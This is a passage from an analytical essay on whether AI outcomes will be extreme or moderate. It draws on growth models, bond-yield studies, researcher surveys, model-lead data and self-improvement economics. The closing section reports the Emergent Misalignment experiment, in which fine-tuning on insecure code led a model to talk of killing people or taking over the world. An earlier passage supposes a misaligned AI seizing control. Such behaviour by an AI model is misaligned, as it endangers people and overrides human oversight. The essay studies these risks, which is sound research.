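where *N* is the number of tasks and each *x* is the amount done of one task. If every *x* is 1, output is 1. Now suppose AI makes half of the tasks infinitely productive. Their terms in the sum fall to zero, the other half still add up to *N*/2, and output is *N*/(*N*/2) = 2. Infinite productivity in half of all tasks only doubles output. In 90% of tasks it would multiply output by 10, and in 99% by 100, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

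The doubling assumes that people do no more of the remaining tasks than before. If the workers whose jobs disappeared moved to those tasks and doubled the amount done, output would double again, to four times its original level. The growth rate also depends on how long the change takes. A doubling over fifty years is growth of 1.4% a year, too slow to count as explosive, but a doubling over five years is growth of about 15% a year.

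In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In the journal version, Jones adds that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. He still thinks it is distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

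Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) estimates the effect of past automation from data on American industries. In its preliminary figures, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation.

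Their forecasts vary widely with the assumed pace of automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites the paper's estimates that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But in the fastest scenario, where everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth is 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

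The two sides can therefore agree on the formula but disagree about how soon AI will be able to do the last tasks. The history of computers supports Jones, because an enormous improvement in one input barely changed the growth rate. That history is weaker evidence about a technology that could do almost every task, including the research needed to automate the rest.

Weak links make moderate incomes more likely, but they don't protect against catastrophe. Jones warns that they may even make the risks arrive sooner. A chain fails if one link breaks, so an AI system superhuman only at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If he is right, weak links delay the explosion of wealth but not the disasters, which shrinks the upper peak of the distribution without removing the lower one.

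### The Dallas Fed's chart

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, June 2025) plots American GDP per person since 1870 and four possible paths to 2050, two moderate and two extreme. One path continues the historical growth trend of about 1.9% a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade. In the third, a "benign singularity", machines learn to produce everything and income rises sharply. In the fourth, humanity goes extinct and GDP per person drops to zero.

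The chart spread widely, and Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* listed extinction, infinite wealth and 0.3% faster growth in its headline. Wynne and Derr attach no numerical probabilities to the three lines, although lines on a chart look equally likely. They write that there is "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme, and call the modest boost more reasonable. Their view resembles a curve with one peak near the historical trend and thin tails on both sides.

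The modest boost comes from the low end of a range of estimates by economists at Goldman Sachs, who put the possible gain at 0.3 to 3 percentage points of growth a year for a decade. After ten years, income would be about 3% above trend at the low end and about a third above trend at the high end, which is still far short of a singularity.

Later scenarios include some intermediate outcomes. RAND, a research organisation, simulated growth from 2025 to 2045 and found that AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points a year, though it warns against treating its scenarios as predictions. In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) describe a modest scenario, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, and an extreme one, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year.

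### Why either extreme should raise interest rates

Market prices might offer evidence of probabilities that scenario writers leave out. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save for then and would like to borrow now, while those who expect to be dead have no reason to save. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

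A standard approximation puts both effects in one line:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *γ* is again how fast utility flattens. Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 12% raises it to 13%, and so does a 10% yearly risk of extinction with growth still at 2%. A rate of 13% would show that investors expected something extreme, but it wouldn't show which extreme.

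Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call the extremes "doom" and "bliss" and show that, in a simple model, asset prices cannot be used to distinguish them, because money is useless both to people who are dead and to people who already have everything they want. Share prices are no better as a guide because, according to Chow and colleagues, explosive growth would raise future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, while the prospect of extinction would lower share prices.

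Interest rates also give only a rough measure of the total probability of the two extremes. Suppose a bond pays out once, in thirty years, and either extreme would make the payment worthless. A 10% chance of an extreme in that time lowers the bond's price by 10%, which raises its yearly yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance raises the yield by about 2.3 points. Changes in government borrowing or inflation risk could easily hide the smaller effect.

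Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth by comparing yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later growth. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth, though they describe this comparison as only correlational. They found similar results for ordinary bonds, using inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates. They first made the argument in a 2023 post, *AGI and the EMH*, where they observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong.

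Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less useful, but new goods might make it more useful. Someone who expected a treatment on sale in 2045 to add fifty healthy years to her life might save as much as she could to buy it.

Uncertainty can also keep interest rates low. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer expectations from what companies spend. Five American technology firms spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022 and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. To justify the investment projected through 2027, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another such jump in each of two years, giving a 25% chance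 of none, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Depending on the scenario, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total growth by 2030.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The future is so risky that people save as a precaution, which offsets most of the rise in rates that would come from expecting to be richer. Interest rates can therefore be low even when expected growth is high. The broad range of incomes in the model is again partly an assumption, since they chose even odds to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and didn't include extinction.

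### What bond yields did when AI models came out

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how they changed around the dates when companies released new models. Their first study compared yields on American government bonds 15 trading days before and after releases by five developers in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. To see whether chance could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. For 20-year bonds, random dates produced a result at least as extreme about 2% of the time (p = 0.02).

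They later renamed the paper *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, and the July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. With all the releases pooled and a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value was 0.039 for windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release and 0.132 for windows of 30, so the longer-window result is weak.

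Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how the forecast for general AI changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast date for its arrival moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the group of 17, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows. The result did not depend on any single release, and it held after controlling for economic news and market volatility, at least for longer-term bonds. A stricter test, which shifts the whole series of yields forwards or backwards in time, supported the result for the shorter window but not the longer one.

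If investors had come to expect explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen, but they fell. On the simplest model, this means that each release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points, or both by smaller amounts. Either would be an odd response to news of faster AI progress.

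The size of the falls is also odd, because thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points add up to 3 points. If all the updating was about doom or bliss, investors must have started with a yearly chance of either of at least 3%, or about 60% over thirty years, unless news on other days pushed the other way. If all the updating was about growth, the thirty releases together would have lowered expected yearly growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of the historical trend. These sums suggest that the simplest model is missing something.

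Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI might shift wealth to shareholders, and buyers of safe bonds might save more because they expect to be poorer. Rich households save a large share of their gains, which would also increase demand for bonds. Or AI might improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Under any of these explanations, yields could fall while investors expected the whole economy to grow faster. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't show which explanation is right.

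The economist Caleb Maresca has proposed explanations for both rising and falling interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households competing for wealth because richer households would control more of the AI labour once it existed. In the model, one-year interest rates rose to between 10% and 16% before the technology arrived, compared with about 3% without that competition. Andrews and Farboodi credit a 2026 paper of his with the explanation about shareholders and bond buyers, which predicts falling yields.

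According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren (2026) found that yields fell around releases of models with private weights but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Both kinds of release give investors news about what AI can do, so if the difference is real, investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI at least as much as to how powerful it will become.

### What income leaves out

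The bond studies suggest that investors take AI seriously, but they don't show how much probability investors give to the extremes. Even a perfect measure of that probability would cover only the next few decades of consumption. Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that makes world output grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes extinction. Under this definition, a misaligned system that took control, pushed growth above 30% and kept humans as a protected species would count as aligned. Investors who foresaw it might demand the same high interest rate as investors who foresaw utopia.

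The middle path has the same problem. Suppose income grows by 2% a year until 2056 in two worlds. In one, several democracies share the resources of space and keep debating how to use them. In the other, a single ruler has by then trained AI systems to enforce his constitution permanently. If consumption is the same in both, a thirty-year bond should cost about the same today, although one future might be a hundred times as valuable as the other. Bond prices could reflect a bad but survivable future if it made savers poorer, because they would save more and yields would fall. But digital minds don't buy bonds, so prices would not reflect a future in which companies mistreated billions of them while savers stayed comfortable.

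## Surveys of AI researchers and risk experts

Most surveys about advanced AI ask for a single number, usually the probability of human extinction or a comparable outcome. The answers give an estimate of the probability at the bottom of the distribution, but don't show how respondents would distribute the rest. A few surveys have asked each respondent to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

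### Recent opinion on catastrophe

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at top AI venues. The latest results appeared in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but respondents answered in December 2024.

According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, respondents to the 2024 survey gave an average chance of 18.3% that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median, or middle answer, was 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for the 2023 survey. The doubling of the median overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. In 2024,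 51% of respondents gave such an answer across three versions of the question.

Individual answers varied widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania points out that the 25th percentile of the 2024 answers was 1% and the 75th percentile was 25%, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

More researchers worry about damage short of extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and about 70% thought the same of authoritarian control and growing inequality. Only 46% thought so of a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. These answers don't show which outcomes researchers consider most likely. As Grace and colleagues note of the same question in 2023, a scenario can be worrying because it is probable or because it would be disastrous.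 Authoritarian control could also belong in the middle of the distribution or at the bottom, depending on whether it was permanent.

Opinions about the pace of AI are no better as a guide to the shape of the distribution, because someone might want a slowdown either to prevent extinction or to give workers time to find new jobs. In the 2024 survey, 34% of respondents would have felt most optimistic with faster progress, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

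### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, carried out in 2012 and 2013. The survey asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to give a probability to each of five overall effects on humanity "in the long run". The online form showed the total in red unless it came to 100%.

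AI Impacts has since asked nearly the same question about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2016 medians come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2023 figures from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Shares in the table are percentages. The numbers in brackets are how many people responded to the question or, for 2016, to the whole survey.

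| Respondents | Statistic | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI conference (43) | Mean | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences (72) | Mean | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association (26) | Mean | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
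| Müller and Bostrom: most-cited AI authors (29) | Mean | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| Müller and Bostrom: all four groups (170) | Mean | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (2,704) | Mean | 23 | 29 | 21 | 18 | 9 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 (352) | Median | 20 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (2,704) | Median | 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The means in each row add up to about 100%. The medians add up to only 80% in 2016 and 75% in 2023, because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person.

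The 2023 average has one peak, at "on balance good". Respondents put an average of 32% on the two extreme outcomes, whereas someone with no idea what to expect might give all five outcomes equal probability and so put 40% there. As a group, the respondents leaned towards the middle.

Only the participants from the AGI conferences gave an average with two clear peaks, putting 52% on the extremes and just 12% on each of "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad". Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, and 65% of the participants they invited replied, compared with 10% for the Greek association. The AGI group therefore supplied 42% of the answers but received only 20% of the invitations. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the average for an extremely bad outcome from 18% to about 12%.

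Between 2022 and 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave slightly less probability, on average, to the two extremes. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But Grace and colleagues found no such shift in the medians, and the mean answer to their general question about extinction or severe disempowerment hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The drop is therefore weak evidence that researchers had come to expect milder outcomes.

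### What each researcher expected

Average forecasts don't show how individual researchers distributed their probabilities. The 2023 means would be the same if every researcher had given exactly the mean probability for each of the five outcomes, or if 23% of researchers had been certain of an extremely good outcome, 29% certain of a fairly good one, and so on.

Most individual respondents were uncertain about the outcome. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. AI Impacts concluded that there are few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI.

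A researcher can give some probability to both extremes without having a two-peaked forecast. The 64% would include both a researcher who divides the 100% as 5, 25, 40, 25 and 5, with a single peak in the middle, and one who divides it as 45, 5, 0, 5 and 45, with a peak at each extreme.

The averages limit how many respondents can have made all-or-nothing forecasts, defined here as those that put at least 90% on the two extremes together. Respondents put about 32% on the extremes on average. If 36% of them had made all-or-nothing forecasts, those forecasts alone would have brought the average to at least 0.36 × 90%, or about 32%, so at most about 36% can have done so. The real share was probably much smaller, because 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, so most people contributed something to the average. Some of the all-or-nothing forecasters may also have been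 nearly certain of one extreme, which would give their forecasts one peak.

Researchers were similarly unsure about the rapid acceleration that the usual argument for two peaks assumes. The median respondent in 2023 saw an about even chance that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans was only 10% two years after machines could do every task, and 60% after thirty years.

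### Disagreement is not a forecast

The wide range of estimates in the 2024 survey shows how much researchers disagree about one event, but it doesn't show the shape of any individual researcher's forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario, then corrected it after critics objected that it was a forecast of the panel's opinions.

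Two experts could both answer 23% for different reasons. One might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The other might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every colleague will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. Only the second expert expects one of two clear-cut outcomes.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on the panel expects AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". That would be an enormous change, but it need not mean extinction or utopia.

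### How one peak can look like two

A chart of people's probabilities can have a hump at each end even when their opinions form a single cluster. This happens because probabilities stop at 0 and 100%, while the strength of evidence has no such limits. Statisticians often measure a probability *p* by its log-odds,

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, 99% has 4.6 and 99.9% has 6.9. Equal steps on this scale correspond to equally strong evidence. Evidence that is ten times more likely to appear if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't adds 2.3 to the log-odds. It raises an estimate of 50% to 91%, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it only to 99%.

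Suppose a large group of people answer a poll about the chance of catastrophe, and their answers, converted to log-odds, follow a bell curve centred on 0. The table gives the results for a group whose opinions differ moderately (a standard deviation of 1) and one whose opinions differ a lot (a standard deviation of 3). The numbers are invented.

| Answer in the poll | Range in log-odds | Moderate differences | Large differences |
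|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | below −1.39 | 8% | 32% |
| 20–40% | −1.39 to −0.41 | 26% | 12% |
| 40–60% | −0.41 to 0.41 | 31% | 11% |
| 60–80% | 0.41 to 1.39 | 26% | 12% |
| 80–100% | above 1.39 | 8% | 32% |

The opinions of the group with large differences have a single peak on the log-odds scale, even though the group appears split into doomers and sceptics. It appears split because the middle bins cover short stretches of that scale while the end bins extend without limit, so the lowest bin includes everyone from the mildly doubtful to the utterly dismissive.

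In a chart of expert estimates from 2022, Hanania saw guesses spread roughly evenly from 0.1% to 100% on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same length. If the spread were exactly even, a third of the guesses would lie between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third between 10% and 100%. An ordinary chart with ten equal bins would then show two-thirds of the guesses in the lowest bin, even though opinions did not cluster there.

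The ordinary probability scale is still better for some purposes. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe will care a lot whether its probability is 50% or 10%, and hardly at all whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%. But a chart on that scale can have a hump at each end simply because people disagree widely, even if they don't fall into two schools of thought.

The highest and lowest categories in the five-outcome question also have no outer limit. "Extremely good" ranges from a much happier society on Earth to the best use of every reachable galaxy, and "extremely bad" may include futures far worse than extinction. Someone whose forecast has a single, very wide peak might therefore assign large probabilities to both. This could at least partly explain the two peaks among people from the AGI conferences.

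### What the labels cover

AI Impacts gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome. Common-sense utopia would easily qualify, although it is worth almost nothing on a linear view. The 23% probability that researchers gave to extremely good outcomes in 2023 is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a near-best future. The question is also about the effect on humanity, so respondents could ignore the suffering of animals or digital minds.

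The same survey answers can have one peak or two, depending on whether one takes a linear or a bounded view. Suppose that people never settle space but survive on Earth in all but the extremely bad outcomes. On a linear view, the average forecast then has a single peak near zero. On a bounded view with a ceiling low enough for any tolerable society to reach, 91% of the probability is near the top and 9% is near the bottom.

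A panel of risk experts also described outcomes between harmless and disastrous. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the study. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

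The experts rated 24 kinds of risk on a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and spread their probability over the middle and the catastrophic end. IDM interprets this as uncertainty about how bad the harm would be rather than whether it would occur. These forecasts support a distribution with a broad middle, but only among bad outcomes, because the scale did not include good ones.

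"Catastrophic" here also includes many events from which humanity could recover. The experts defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is only about 0.025% of the world's wealth, and a world that suffered one in 2029 could still go on to have a very good or very bad future.

The panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe of this kind by 2030. If each of the 18 had a 10% chance of doing so and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 85%. If the catastrophes all tended to occur together, that chance might be little more than 10%. The experts thought that with cost-effective countermeasures, only five of the risks would stay above 10%, including the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment,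 and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks.

### Wording and willingness to answer

Small changes in a question can alter the answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent the five-outcome question and one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% |
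| The same, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 9% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control should have the lower probability, but respondents gave it the higher one. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, which is about 2.7 standard errors given the sample sizes and the spread of the answers, and more than chance would usually produce. Perhaps the mention of losing control brought a vivid story to mind.

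The 9% is even stranger because "extremely bad" should include extinction. The five-outcome question also told respondents to assume that machines able to do every task would exist, which ought to raise the risk. Unsure respondents may spread their probability over whatever options they see, which leaves less for each option when there are five than when there are two. Grace and colleagues still consider the answers mostly consistent, since the medians are all 5% or 10%.

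Other studies have found much larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite one by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on which of two ways they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other unlikely events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the general question before the event began, about three times the figure for AI researchers. The gap could have several causes, since the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the question had an extra phrase about AI advances continuing unimpeded, and people picked a range instead of writing a number.

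Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example.

Of the people invited, 15% responded in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Because so few responded, the share among everyone invited could in principle be as low as 6% or as high as 91%. But it would differ greatly from 38% only if people's views strongly affected whether they replied.

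AI Impacts tried to keep researchers' views on AI from affecting who responded by hiding the topic in its invitations, paying respondents and sending many reminders. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the questions annoyed them. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* adds that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Similar response rates across traits such as career stage or country don't rule out a difference of opinion between respondents and nonrespondents, because nobody knows what the people who ignored the invitation think about extinction.

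Survey results also depend on who is invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people who go into AI research may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six venues. According to Portfolio, the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The survey may therefore be missing forecasts from the researchers who know most about the newest systems.

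## Evidence from AI developers, experiments and incidents so far

AI companies already compete for a lead, AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors, and alignment sometimes fails. The usual argument for a bimodal distribution of outcomes starts from these developments. The evidence so far can't show how good the future will be, but it gives some idea of whether small leads grow and whether an AI system that goes wrong in one respect goes wrong in all of them.

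### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from over 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, seventeen models held first place, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks. If leads in AI already tended to grow, each leader should have been harder to overtake than the one before, but GPT-4, the first of these leaders, stayed ahead the longest.

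These changes are between models, and the old and new leaders often come from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98, so the company was ahead continuously for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, however small. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with an uncertainty range of about 158 to 169. A gap this small is better evidence against one company pulling far ahead than the number of changes in leader is.

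The index mostly covers models that outsiders can use, so it could miss a company's lead in models it has not released. For example, Epoch's data lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without a score. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's advantage comes from systems that it uses internally.

Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, so comparing these models with the leading ones shows how far the leaders are ahead of what is available to everyone. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 ECI points between the two in the first months of 2026. The table gives the lag in time, as reported in that analysis, on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, and in its comparison of American and Chinese models.

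| Models compared with the leaders | What Epoch measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Open-weight, January to May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| Open-weight, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Open-weight, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| Chinese, since 2023 | Overall capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

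Two government bodies have tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the model 4 to 7 months behind the leading models in cyber capability, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

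A lag of a few months that neither disappears nor steadily grows fits a world with several competitors better than one with a single winner. But this evidence is limited, because the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability if progress speeds up. Followers may also keep up partly by studying the leaders' products or training on their outputs, and a leader that expected to take control could stop selling access. Companies in the United States developed every model that has led the index since 2023, so the record is also compatible with MacAskill's expectation that one country or alliance will become far more powerful than the rest.

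### Feedback in AI research

A small lead can become decisive only if AI systems speed up AI research, and they already do some of that research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

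Claude's share of the work differs from the resulting gain in research speed. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none. If everything else went at the old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with the other 74%, or lower, since people still have to supervise it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, without more human researchers, more chips or more of any other outside input. They multiply three numbers:

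*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r*, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. The number *e* is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra ECI point, and *c* measures how many ECI points developers gain from better algorithms.

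Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. This means that ideas get harder to find, and developers have to double their effort each time efficiency doubles to keep up the pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate *c* at 6.5, so a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Those points would have to make the AI systems useful enough to double research effort, which requires each point to add about 15% to that effort.

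Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported being about four times as productive with Claude, which works out to 9% for each of those points. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

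This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain figures. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and they cite a survey of technical workers that gives a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. The next table shows the results of their formula with these alternatives and the other numbers unchanged. A result above 1 means progress would keep accelerating by itself.

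| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Result if efficiency triples each year | Result if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The bottom right-hand result is probably too high. If algorithms have improved faster lately, that may be partly because research effort has also grown faster than threefold, which would lower *r*. OpenAI, for example, has reported that the share of its research computing power used for coding by its own AI systems grew a hundredfold in six months. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising. They find no self-sustaining acceleration now but don't rule it out in the near future.

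Self-sustaining acceleration in AI research need not produce a winner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which improvements that organisations share can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even though no single organisation's research is. In an example with invented numbers, each unit of progress at either of two companies leads to another 0.6 units at that company and 0.5 at its rival, which learns from published papers, former employees and the finished product. Each company's progress would die away if it worked alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. Together they gain 1.1 units from each unit of progress, so total progress keeps growing. But an extra unit at one company widens the gap between them by only 0.1 units in the next round and by even less after that. The gap would amplify itself only if each unit of a company's progress led to over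 one unit more progress at that company than at its rival.

The 9% figure also gives a rough idea of how much today's gaps matter. An 8-point advantage would make research about twice as productive, so a developer with the best closed model would have a considerable edge over one that had to rely on open-weight models. The 0.3-point gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 would increase productivity by less than 3%. Rivals can also usually pay to use the leader's model, in which case both get most of the benefit.

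Cunningham and colleagues expect any near-term acceleration to be narrow, because AI systems improve fastest at tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. It might also come in spurts, because any part of training that AI can't yet speed up would limit the overall pace, like the weak links Jones describes in the wider economy. Local opposition can slow progress too. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. All of this would favour an uneven world with several powers, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that an acceleration could also turn small gaps in technical skill into large gaps in power.

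### One bad habit, many bad habits

An experiment by Betley and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), offers some support for the view that alignment either succeeds or fails as a whole. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. None of the examples expressed a wish to hurt anyone. Afterwards the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by talking of killing people or taking over the world. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

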